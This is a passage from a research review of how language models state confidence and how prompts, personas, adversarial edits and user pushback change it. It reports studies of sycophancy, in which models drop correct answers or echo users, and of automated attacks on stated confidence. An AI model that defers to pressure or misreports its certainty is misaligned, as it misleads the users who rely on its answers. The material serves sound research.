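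Some of the gap may also come from other differences between the prompts, which vary in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer") and format (a conversation versus a single message). The effect for Qwen3 (30B) is large enough that ownership probably plays some part, but a cleaner test would change only the name attached to the answer.

As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest showing the model its own answer as if the user had supplied it. On open-ended versions of the MMLU questions, this lowered the ECE of written percentages by 0.15 on average. Much of that gain could come from lowering every percentage an overconfident model gives. With both kinds of prompt, confidence in right answers overlapped heavily with confidence in wrong ones, so the remedy may do little to help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

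### High confidence in incompatible answers

Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the same experiment, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the rating method, when the model appeared to have given the answers. It was still between 135% and 243% when the user supplied them.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes suggestibility as an explanation. A model with little information about a topic may be more confident in a claim because the claim appears in its prompt. In the paper's example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

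To test this, they had Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and then asked it separately whether each candidate was right. They measured confidence as the probability that it would reply "yes", and corrected for candidates that meant the same thing. The total confidence across a question's candidates was higher, on average, for questions that the model had got wrong. This fits the idea that models are most suggestible where they know least, although the total also exceeded 100% for many questions that the model got right.

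Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that this is not necessarily irrational. People who name a birth year in a question often have some reason for choosing it, so each prompt contains slightly different evidence. This argument is weaker for the multiple-choice results, because all four options appear in every prompt and only the proposed answer changes.

Their method, DINCO, corrects the inflation by dividing the confidence in an answer by the total for that answer and its rivals:

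corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ (confidence in the answer + total confidence in its rivals)

If the total is below 100%, the confidence stays the same. If a model gives 60% to each of three birth years, the total is 180% and each year drops to 33%. DINCO then averages this figure with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. Both measures are useful because the answer a model is most likely to generate is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. DINCO's ECE was lower than the best rival method's by an average of 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.09 on SimpleQA.

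The correction assumes that a model inflates its confidence in all the rival answers by about the same factor. It also takes several extra queries. Software outside the model calculates the corrected number, so the model's own wording stays as confident as before.

Calibration training may not remove this problem. RLCR and ConfTuner grade a model only on its confidence in the answer it has just given. A model could therefore earn the highest possible reward and still assign 60% confidence to each of five incompatible answers when users paste them in one at a time. Developers could discourage this by adding supplied answers to the training set, some right and some wrong, and grading the model's confidence in those as well.

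### Reframing the same facts

A prompt can also frame the same situation differently. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from more than 24,000 decisions between two options, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They rewrote each one in three ways, by describing the scenario in terms that favor certain values, by stressing short-term or long-term consequences, and by making one option more vivid. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then chose between the options several times, and the majority choice counted as the decision.

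Reframing reversed 28.6% of decisions. But these models reverse some decisions even under plain paraphrase, so the comparison in the table is more informative than that figure alone. The table's last two columns count only reversals in which the share of samples choosing an option moved by at least 15 percentage points. All figures are averages over the three models.

| Type of framing | Reversed by framing | Reversed by paraphrase | Large shift, framing | Large shift, paraphrase |
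|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 41% | 20% | 34% | 13% |
| Short or long term | 30% | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% | 10% | 6% |

Value framing doubled the rate of reversals, while vividness did not increase it overall. The comparison slightly favors framing because the rewritten versions, unlike the neutral paraphrases, pushed toward the option the model had first rejected.

Some of the rewrites may also not have preserved the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader who saw only the second description would reasonably be less inclined to remove the post. The researchers had a language model rate how well each rewrite preserved the facts, and the ratings were high, but the standard was generous if this example passed.

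Hwang and colleagues' results are relevant to stated confidence, even though they didn't ask for it, because agreement among repeated samples is a standard estimate of internal confidence. If a model chooses one patient in nine of ten samples under the first description but only four of ten under the second, a faithful model should report less confidence after the second. Better training in how to express confidence wouldn't stop the model's choices from changing with the description. Existing prompts meant to make models more objective didn't help either, and some made the reversals more common.

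### Assigning a role

Many prompts give the model a role, and the earliest results on how this affects confidence were reassuring. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that adding "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" made almost no difference to stated confidence, accuracy, ECE or AUROC. The models in that study stated their confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, whatever the question. Stated confidence was already so high that a confident role could barely raise it, but a cautious role could have lowered it a lot.

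Roles that imply a level of knowledge have a clearer effect. Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Each model estimated how many questions in a group it could answer correctly, as in the request described earlier. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

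Xu and colleagues found that demographic roles also affected two of the models. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet became underconfident in every role tested. Both were less confident as women than as men or nonbinary people, and less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. Accuracy again barely changed. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for every group. The results for race are hard to use because the paper describes Asian personas as the most confident in one place and as underconfident in another.

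When a model playing a layman gives a low confidence estimate, the number may be a sensible forecast for the character, since real laymen would get fewer expert physics questions right. But the model still answers with its full knowledge, so users can't rely on the estimate to judge the answer. The expert role is more worrying because it makes the same answers look more reliable.

An expert role also doesn't reliably raise accuracy to match the extra confidence. *Principled Personas* (2025) compared the accuracy of several models with and without such roles. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. But when Gemma-2-27B played a narrow specialist, its accuracy fell significantly in 22% of tasks, twice as many as improved. Roles unrelated to the task often lowered accuracy in all the models. Studies of personas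 therefore need to measure accuracy under each persona rather than assume it stays fixed.

Prompts can also describe the user. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, told GPT-4o that its user was either friendly or adversarial, then challenged its answers over several turns. GPT-4o was right about 71% of the time with the adversarial description and with no description, but 64% of the time with the friendly one. A plausible reading is that GPT-4o changes its answers more easily when challenged by a user described as friendly.

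The same study tracked GPT-4o's confidence, which fluctuated more with the friendly description. This confidence was calculated from token probabilities, not written by GPT-4o as a number. Large changes in confidence about the answer would look small, because the measure averages over the fixed phrase "The correct answer:" as well as the answer itself. If GPT-4o gave each of the four fixed tokens a probability of 100% and the answer only 50%, the score would be 0.5 to the power of one fifth, or 0.87.

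### Whether a role changes more than the tone

When giving a model a role changes how confident it says it is, the model may only be speaking in character, or it may have become more or less certain. If its accuracy stays the same, that is only weak evidence that just the tone has changed, because a model could become less sure of its answers without changing many of them.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five period types. A model playing Darwin in 1882, for instance, would say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones, then checked whether such claims moved toward the true side during role-play. On their scale, 0 is the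 average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

A system prompt was enough to make Llama adopt the character every time it was asked about its identity, but it hardly changed the probe's reading. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers changed the reading by only 0.05. Two deeper forms of training had more effect. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of the character's outlook. The other form induces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly. The table gives the results for Llama. The last two columns show how often it stood by a false claim after a challenge, and how often it relied on the claim to answer a further question.

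| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the other two, mostly because the harmful training affects different subjects. Its shift of 0.28 is for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. But its scores did predict behavior to some extent, since Llama was more likely to defend claims with higher scores.

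These results suggest that a role assigned in a prompt mostly changes the tone. If a model playing Darwin says it is certain about the aether, the certainty belongs to the character, and the model's internal activations still mark the claim as false. The layman and expert results probably have a similar explanation, but this is an inference, because Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth and Xu and colleagues measured stated confidence. A direct test would assign the role, keep the answer fixed, and record both the model's numerical confidence and the output of a probe for correctness.

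The same inference doesn't apply to a character trained into a model. Open Character Training also made Llama deny modern facts that its character would have rejected, 37.5 percentage points more often than before. When training has this effect, a change in stated confidence may reflect a real change in what the model treats as true.

### Automated attacks

The strongest test is an automated search for prompts that make stated confidence fail. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) wrote programs that repeatedly change a prompt, read the model's stated confidence, and keep the changes that lower it. Some programs make small edits to the question, such as typos, synonyms, and swapped or missing words. Others search for a fixed string that lowers confidence when added to many different questions. None of the programs needs access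 to the model's internals.

Obadinma and Zhu attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and questions that take several steps of reasoning. They checked the main results on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. None of the four models had special calibration training. The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Most of the defenses they tried either failed or made the problem worse.

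The typical effect was much smaller than the headline figure. Replacing, swapping or removing words in the question lowered average confidence by 7.6 percentage points across the two main models, and synonym attacks lowered it by 5.8 points. The table shows results for the first kind of edit on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, for four ways of asking for confidence.

| What the model was asked for | Llama-3-8B: confidence | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
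|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 87% → 83% | 57% | 94% → 93% | 22% |
| Reasoning first | 87% → 83% | 86% | 92% → 90% | 19% |
| Confidence at every step | 61% → 50% | 43% | 69% → 59% | 28% |
| Average of several replies | 88% → 77% | 100% | 93% → 90% | 22% |

GPT-3.5 looks very robust in the first row, but it writes about 94% for nearly everything, so its confidence carries little information that could be lost. Asking the models to state their confidence at every step produced the lowest initial values and the largest changes.

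Part of the drop comes from searching over many edits and keeping the lowest result. If confidence varies by a few points each time the wording changes, the lowest of ten attempts will be below average even if no edit lowers confidence more than any other rewording would. The last row is the most susceptible to this because sampling several replies adds randomness, which would occasionally produce a lower number even without an edit. A fair baseline would be the lowest result from the same number of harmless edits.

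Lower confidence may also be the right response to some of these edits, because removing a word can make a question ambiguous. It is more troubling that the word edits changed 42% of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over all the datasets. If accuracy fell faster than confidence, an attack designed to lower the model's confidence would have left it more overconfident. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened, because 74% of wrong answers changed too, and some of them presumably became right.

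The programs searched only for lower confidence, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could raise it. Raising it would usually be more dangerous, because a user who sees too much confidence may act on a bad answer rather than just waste time checking a good one. General chat models already give such high numbers that there is little room to raise them. Still, the expert role raised estimates in all three models that Xu and colleagues tested, even without a search.

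A model trained for calibration should write "30%" after many hard questions, which gives an attacker far more room to raise its confidence than a model stuck at 95% does. It would also use more of the scale, so its numbers might move more under attack, and it could look less robust by this measure while being more useful. A proper test would search for edits that raise confidence and edits that lower it, then compare each change in confidence with the change in accuracy on the edited questions.

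## User pressure over several turns of conversation

How far a user's objection should lower a model's confidence depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. In the earlier canal example, users were three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, so the model's confidence should have fallen from 70% to about 44%.

Longer conversations complicate this because users repeat themselves. If the same user objects four times without giving a new reason, the last three objections add almost no information, so the model's confidence should stay near the 44% it reached after the first. A model that treated each objection as new evidence would divide its odds by three each time and end at about 3%.

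### Comparing the change with Bayes' rule

*BASIL* tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a model reads half of a negotiation and puts the chance of a deal at 40%. It also estimates that an offer of free delivery would appear in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and in 20% of those that don't. If the offer then appears, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

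(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

The researchers ask for the new probability in three ways. One prompt contains no opinion, one adds that a named third party believes there will be a deal, and one adds that the user believes it. Suppose the model answers 70%, 74% and 85%. The researchers compare these answers in log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], because a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. In this example, the third party's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.20, and attributing the opinion to the user instead raises them by another 0.69, which is the measure of sycophancy.

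The distance between the model's answer and the Bayesian answer of 67% is a separate measure, and it grew from 3 points to 18. Sycophancy can also shrink this distance by accident. If the model had underreacted to the offer and answered 50%, a user's opinion that pushed it to 65% would have brought it closer to 67% without improving its reasoning. Both increases and decreases in distance appeared in the experiments, which covered unfinished conversations, moral judgments and cultural norms.

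The table converts the average shifts into percentages for a claim that a model puts at 50% when nobody gives an opinion.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral (7B) | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o-mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama shifted about equally far toward the user's position. But GPT-4o-mini shifted nearly as far when the position came from a third party, while Llama shifted only when it came from the user. A test without the third party would not have shown this difference.

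The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed, which is fair only when the prompt gives no information about either. The distance measure is harsher. Its Bayesian answer gives the user's opinion no weight, so it penalizes a model that sensibly treats the opinion as weak evidence.

### Deference in ordinary prose

A model can also defer to a user through its wording, without reversing its answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this by degree. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, up to 32 per claim, that ranged from skeptical to convinced. Two language models read each prompt and reply and estimated what odds the writer would accept in a bet on the claim. For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

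log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the reply's support for a claim doesn't depend on what the user seems to think.

GLM-5.2 scored 28 in conversation. At that score, if its reply to a neutral user expresses 50% confidence in a claim, its reply would express about 40% when the user seems to put the claim at 20%, and about 60% when the user seems to put it at 80%. Counting reversed answers could easily miss a change of that size.

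| Flagship model, August 2026 | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

In the last column, the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true. The researchers kept only tasks in which the truth clearly matters, such as a doctor's request for a discharge report stating that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk. All 18 models deferred more in these tasks than in conversation. A model can do the task and still correct the claim. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a requested health sign but replaced an exaggerated figure.

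The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. When the two judges scored separately, one gave every model an instruction score 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. Botas and colleagues also screened out prompts that contained new evidence, so a model that ignored good evidence would get a perfect score. All the prompts are single messages, so the scores don't measure how models respond when a user persists.

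### How much weight a user's certainty deserves

Models usually shift further toward a user's view when the user sounds sure. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models on moral dilemmas, debate questions and comparisons of two texts, adding matched remarks for and against an answer. The remarks ranged from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", and the more certain wording generally had more effect. The researchers count this as sycophancy because certainty adds no facts. That seems too strict, since a listener should give more weight to a confident speaker if confident speakers are right more often.

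Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked models to predict how unfinished conversations would turn out. When simulated users suggested a wrong outcome, Qwen2 72B's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points if the user claimed to be 80% sure, and by 17 points if the user claimed to be only 20% sure. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 42 points in both cases.

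The models therefore adjusted far too little. If a question has two possible outcomes, a user who is 20% sure of one is 80% sure of the other, so a model that relies on the user's judgment should move away from the suggested outcome. Users would also have trouble noticing the influence, because only 1.5% of the models' written explanations mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion.

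In these experiments, the Brier score of the models' stated confidence was lower (better) with user suggestions than without them, by 0.076 when every suggestion was wrong and by 0.123 when every one was right. However, the confidence was first rescaled to fit the data, separately for each mix of suggestions, so the better scores may not mean that the confidence estimates held up under pressure. If all the suggestions are wrong and the model usually follows them, nearly all its answers will be wrong, and a constant low estimate will score well. The best constant estimate has a Brier score of 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 10% accuracy.

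Another of their measures supports this explanation. In a mixed set of forecasting prompts, the rescaled confidence explained only about 1% of the variation in whether answers were right. Sicilia and colleagues improved it by making the rescaling formula also account for whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. For stated confidence, the share explained rose to 2.2% if the users' own confidence was well calibrated, but fell to almost zero if it wasn't. The rescaling also happens outside the model, so it doesn't change the confidence the model writes.

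### Calibration after an objection

Research on pushback began by counting changed answers. In early work recounted in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), Laban and others showed in 2023 that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy, and Sharma and others traced sycophancy partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked whether confidence also stays accurate. They put short factual questions to three ordinary chat models and replied to each answer with one of eight messages, chosen at random. The messages included mild doubt, an insult and a claim that most people would disagree, and only one proposed a different answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence before and after the first message.

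| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled on trivia, while Gemma's rose only slightly on two datasets and not at all on the third. The error probably rose because accuracy fell further than confidence. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in Llama, but they calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of using the number the model writes. ECE doesn't indicate whether the written confidence was too high or too low.

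Figures for later turns need more caution because the researchers ended a conversation once the model changed its answer. The third-turn figures therefore cover only answers the model had kept through the second turn.

Their remedy, MTCal, is a small network that uses the model's hidden states to estimate whether the current answer is right. They trained it on conversations containing objections. Its target for each answer was the average accuracy of answers at the same turn with about the same token probability. After the first objection, MTCal's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.09 on every model and dataset. But the training didn't change the language model, so a user who asks it for its confidence gets the same unreliable number as before. The researchers also used MTCal's estimates to guide the model's choice of words, which made its answers more accurate under pressure but didn't train it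 to state its confidence better.

In one conversation, a model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the network estimated a 0.65 probability that the answer was correct. The user objected twice, once calling the answer stupid. The model repeated it each time, and the estimate rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, the estimate dropped to 0.44. A rise after an objection is reasonable if answers that a model repeats despite objections are usually right, and the network could learn how often they are because its training included later turns.

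### Separating the objection from the suggested answer

A user who says "No, it was 1859" is both objecting to the model's answer and supplying another. Tran tested the two separately on several open chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received different follow-up messages about the same answers.

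| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Agreement, then the same request | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
| Objection only | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| Correct answer only | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Objection and correct answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| Objection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

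Tran concludes that the model changes its answer when the user supplies a different one, but not when the user only objects. This holds when the model is correcting wrong answers, but an objection alone made it abandon 60% of its right ones.

The results may understate the effect of asking again, because the request told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. But even after the plain message "Again, briefly", the model corrected only four answers. It abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user simply stated a wrong one, and corrected 70% of its wrong answers when the user stated the right one. It apparently had little ability to judge which suggestions to trust.

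Of the 81 errors that remained after the first request, starting a new chat corrected none, and repeating the request up to the tenth turn corrected three. Giving the model the option to abstain worked a little better as a signal of error. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly.

Evidence that didn't contain the answer could do harm. For each question, Tran showed four models one sentence from a related document. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the stubborn errors, while those without it corrected 2% to 12%. The sentences without the answer also made the models give up 22% to 70% of their previously correct answers.

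Tran compared four measures of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence before and after an objection that supplied a wrong answer. One was a probe trained to predict correctness at the first turn and then left unchanged. Another was self-evaluation, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its current answer was true or false.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
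| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Frozen probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On the 30 questions where the model gave in to the user and switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" in self-evaluation fell by 0.85 on average. That probability must therefore have averaged at least 0.85 for the original answers and at most 0.15 for the replacements, which means the model switched to answers that it rated, on average, as unlikely to be true.

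Stated confidence was much less useful to the user. It fell by 0.17 when the objection supplied a wrong answer and by 0.15 when it supplied the correct one, so a user could hardly tell from the drop alone whether the conversation had made the answer better or worse.

The frozen probe was misleading in a different way. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate rose by 0.38 on average, although nothing had made the answer more likely to be right. The estimate also rose when the model adopted a correct answer, so it seemed to rise for whatever answer the model settled on. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, the rise for repeated wrong answers was still clear for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not for the other four models. At the least, a probe trained on first answers can't be assumed to work later in a conversation.

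### Why calibration error rose in one experiment and fell in another

Zhang and colleagues found that the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on trivia rose from 0.44 to 0.58 after an objection, while Tran found that it fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Both experiments used the same model and dataset, so the difference must have another cause.

In Tran's figures, the model's average confidence fell from 28% to 10% after the objection, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. It was underconfident by about 31 points before the objection and 34 points after, so the drop in confidence didn't make it better calibrated.

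ECE could still fall because it adds up errors in both directions. At the first turn, an ECE of 0.50 with an average gap of 0.31 implies about 0.40 of underconfidence and 0.09 of overconfidence in different groups of answers. After the objection, the same calculation gives 0.36 and 0.02. Pushing nearly every number toward zero had removed most of the overconfidence but left the model's confidence in its right answers far too low. However, the higher AUROC shows that the remaining differences in confidence had become more informative about which answers were right.

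Different starting levels of confidence probably explain much of the conflict. An average stated confidence of 28% is very unusual for a chat model, which suggests that Tran's way of asking for confidence produced low numbers. If Zhang and colleagues' version produced the high numbers that chat models usually give, a drop in accuracy would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy unless confidence fell just as far. The average stated confidence would settle the question, but their paper doesn't report it.

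The messages also differed. All of Tran's objections in this comparison named a wrong answer, whereas seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight messages named none. In Tran's experiment, accuracy fell to 30% after an objection that named no answer and to 44% after one that named a wrong answer, while stated confidence fell by about the same amount in both cases. An overconfident model would therefore look worse after an objection that named no answer.

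Part of the fall in confidence had nothing to do with disagreement, since Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence dropped by 0.10 even when the user agreed with it. An extra turn was enough to lower it, and a researcher without that comparison would mistake the drop for a response to pressure. The effect was specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4's confidence rose after all four main messages, including both kinds of objection.

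### Persuasion and the effect of asking for confidence

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied pressure for longer. Six chat models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then faced up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer. The arguments appealed to logic, authority or emotion, or repeated the claim. After each round, a separate prompt checked each model's answer.

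In one version of the experiment, the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. They became less robust on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. The researchers had expected the ratings to help, because people who reflect on how sure they are often become harder to persuade.

Decreases in 12 of 18 results are weak evidence for a general rule. If each result were a coin toss, there would be at least 12 decreases about 12% of the time. Mistral 7B's rate on general facts rose instead, from 9% to 45% in the standard condition. The safer conclusion is that asking for confidence changes how easily a model gives way, in a direction that depends on the model.

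The robustness measure adds some noise. It is 100% minus the share of questions on which the model started with a right answer and ended with a wrong one, so a question the model gets wrong from the start counts as robust. If asking for confidence makes first answers less accurate, it will also make the model look more robust. This could explain a little of Mistral's gain, but hardly all 36 points.

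These results matter for every experiment that tracks stated confidence through a conversation, because asking the model for its confidence may change how it behaves. One precaution is to ask for each rating in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model doesn't see the request or its rating in later turns.

Good arguments should also move a model more than bare assertions, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer to challenge the other. About half of the challenges were correct. The table gives the average share of challenges that eight models accepted.

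| Form of the challenge | Accepted when the model was wrong | Accepted when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, no user | 55.7% | 31.1% |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Formal, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Among the formal challenges, models were much more likely to accept those that included reasoning, and better reasoning tended to be more persuasive. But they accepted the bare assertion in the last row 84.5% of the time overall, compared with 56.1% for the formal challenge with full reasoning. They accepted the formal challenge that gave only an answer 24.1% of the time, although the bare assertion contained no more information. Casual wording may not fully explain this difference, because the formal version also told the model to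 consider its earlier analysis.

In every row, the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they weren't simply deferring to the user. They were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they were shown the two answers side by side, with no user involved. Kim and Khashabi recorded answers but not confidence, so their results don't show whether the models that gave in also became less confident.

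### Whether low confidence should make a model easier to move

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to change, and confidence usually fell over several rounds before the answer changed. Bayes' rule requires some of this, even though it may look like a weakness of honest uncertainty.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the three-to-one ratio from the canal example holds. After one objection, 95% confidence should fall to 86%, and the model should keep its answer. Confidence of 70% should fall to 44%, and the model should switch. The objection is equally strong evidence in both cases, lowering the log-odds by 1.10, but only the less certain answer changes because it started closer to 50%.

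A calibrated model should therefore change its answers more often than one that writes "95%" after everything, so tests that count only changed answers will unfairly penalize it. It would be a fault if the model's log-odds shifted more when it started out less sure, or shifted repeatedly in response to the same objection. Huang and colleagues' confidence ratings make it hard to distinguish these faults from proper updating, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

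One good reason for the size of the shift to vary with confidence is that a model tends to be unsure about obscure questions, and users may know less about those too. An objection would then be weaker evidence and should move the log-odds less. The opposite can hold for questions about the user's own work or town, where the model is unsure but the user is well informed.

### Training models to withstand pressure

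The conversation experiments above started with ordinary chat models, not ones trained with RLCR or ConfTuner, so they don't show how well calibration training holds up when a user objects. Training models to resist persuasion is a separate approach, and it can teach them to reject valid objections as easily as it teaches them to tell valid objections from invalid ones.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which it had given in, teaching it to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the right answer. The table shows robustness on new cases, first when the model was not asked for its confidence and then when it was.

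| Model | Plain: before | Plain: after | With confidence: before | With confidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 98.6% | 46.0% | 98.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 35.7% | 79.3% | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 33.1% | 63.1% | 21.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 39.2% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 17.3% |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini was almost impossible to persuade, but every argument in the test was for a wrong answer, so a model that had learned to ignore users would score just as well. A plain instruction to maintain correct answers had already raised GPT-4o-mini to 95.0%, so fine-tuning added little for this model.

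Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic made some of them more so. Having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite nearly eliminated sycophancy in most of them. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user's view on debate questions, leaned further against it.

Of these interventions, the two in *BASIL* come closest to training stated confidence directly. Both use Llama 3.2 1B, the most sycophantic model in the paper's comparison. One, BayesSFT, fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own most consistent probabilities and teaches it to give the same number whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. The other, BayesDPO, shows it two candidate probabilities and rewards the one closer to the Bayesian answer.

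Both methods made the model's probabilities more consistent with Bayes' rule, but their effects on sycophancy were mixed. When the model started at 50% on a claim, the user's opinion originally moved it to 76%, compared with 68% after BayesSFT and 67% after BayesDPO. A stranger's opinion originally had almost no effect, but it moved the model to 66% after BayesSFT and 57% after BayesDPO. BayesSFT therefore removed most of the difference between the user's influence and a stranger's, but largely by making the model defer to strangers as well. When the researchers averaged five sampled estimates, the total shift toward the user was larger after BayesSFT than before.

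The training also targeted consistency rather than accuracy. A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be inaccurate because its starting estimate was bad. A model that learns to give the same number regardless of anyone's opinion also won't change it for a user who knows the answer.

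## Probes and interventions inside the model

When a model writes "70% confident", the number may reflect an assessment the model has already made, or it may only follow the style of the training text and the question's surface features. Researchers can rarely tell which from the outputs alone, so they also examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer to predict the next word. The models in these studies had no special calibration training.

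### What probes and interventions can show

If a probe, a small classifier, can predict from a model's activations whether its answers are right, the activations contain information about correctness. The model may still not use that information. For example, when a model adds two numbers, a probe could probably identify the language of the question, although the sum doesn't depend on it.

Researchers have to intervene in a model's computation to find out whether it uses the information. They can steer the activations in a chosen direction, copy activations from one question into another, or block attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. If the model's stated confidence then changes as predicted, the part they altered affects it. Steering strongly enough may change the output through a route the model seldom uses, while blocking can miss a route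 that matters if the model can use another one instead.

### An estimate stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that stated confidence reflects something internal to the model. It examines whether a model computes its confidence only when asked, or assesses its answer immediately and retrieves that assessment later. The main model studied, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions without written reasoning. Its stated confidence was fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

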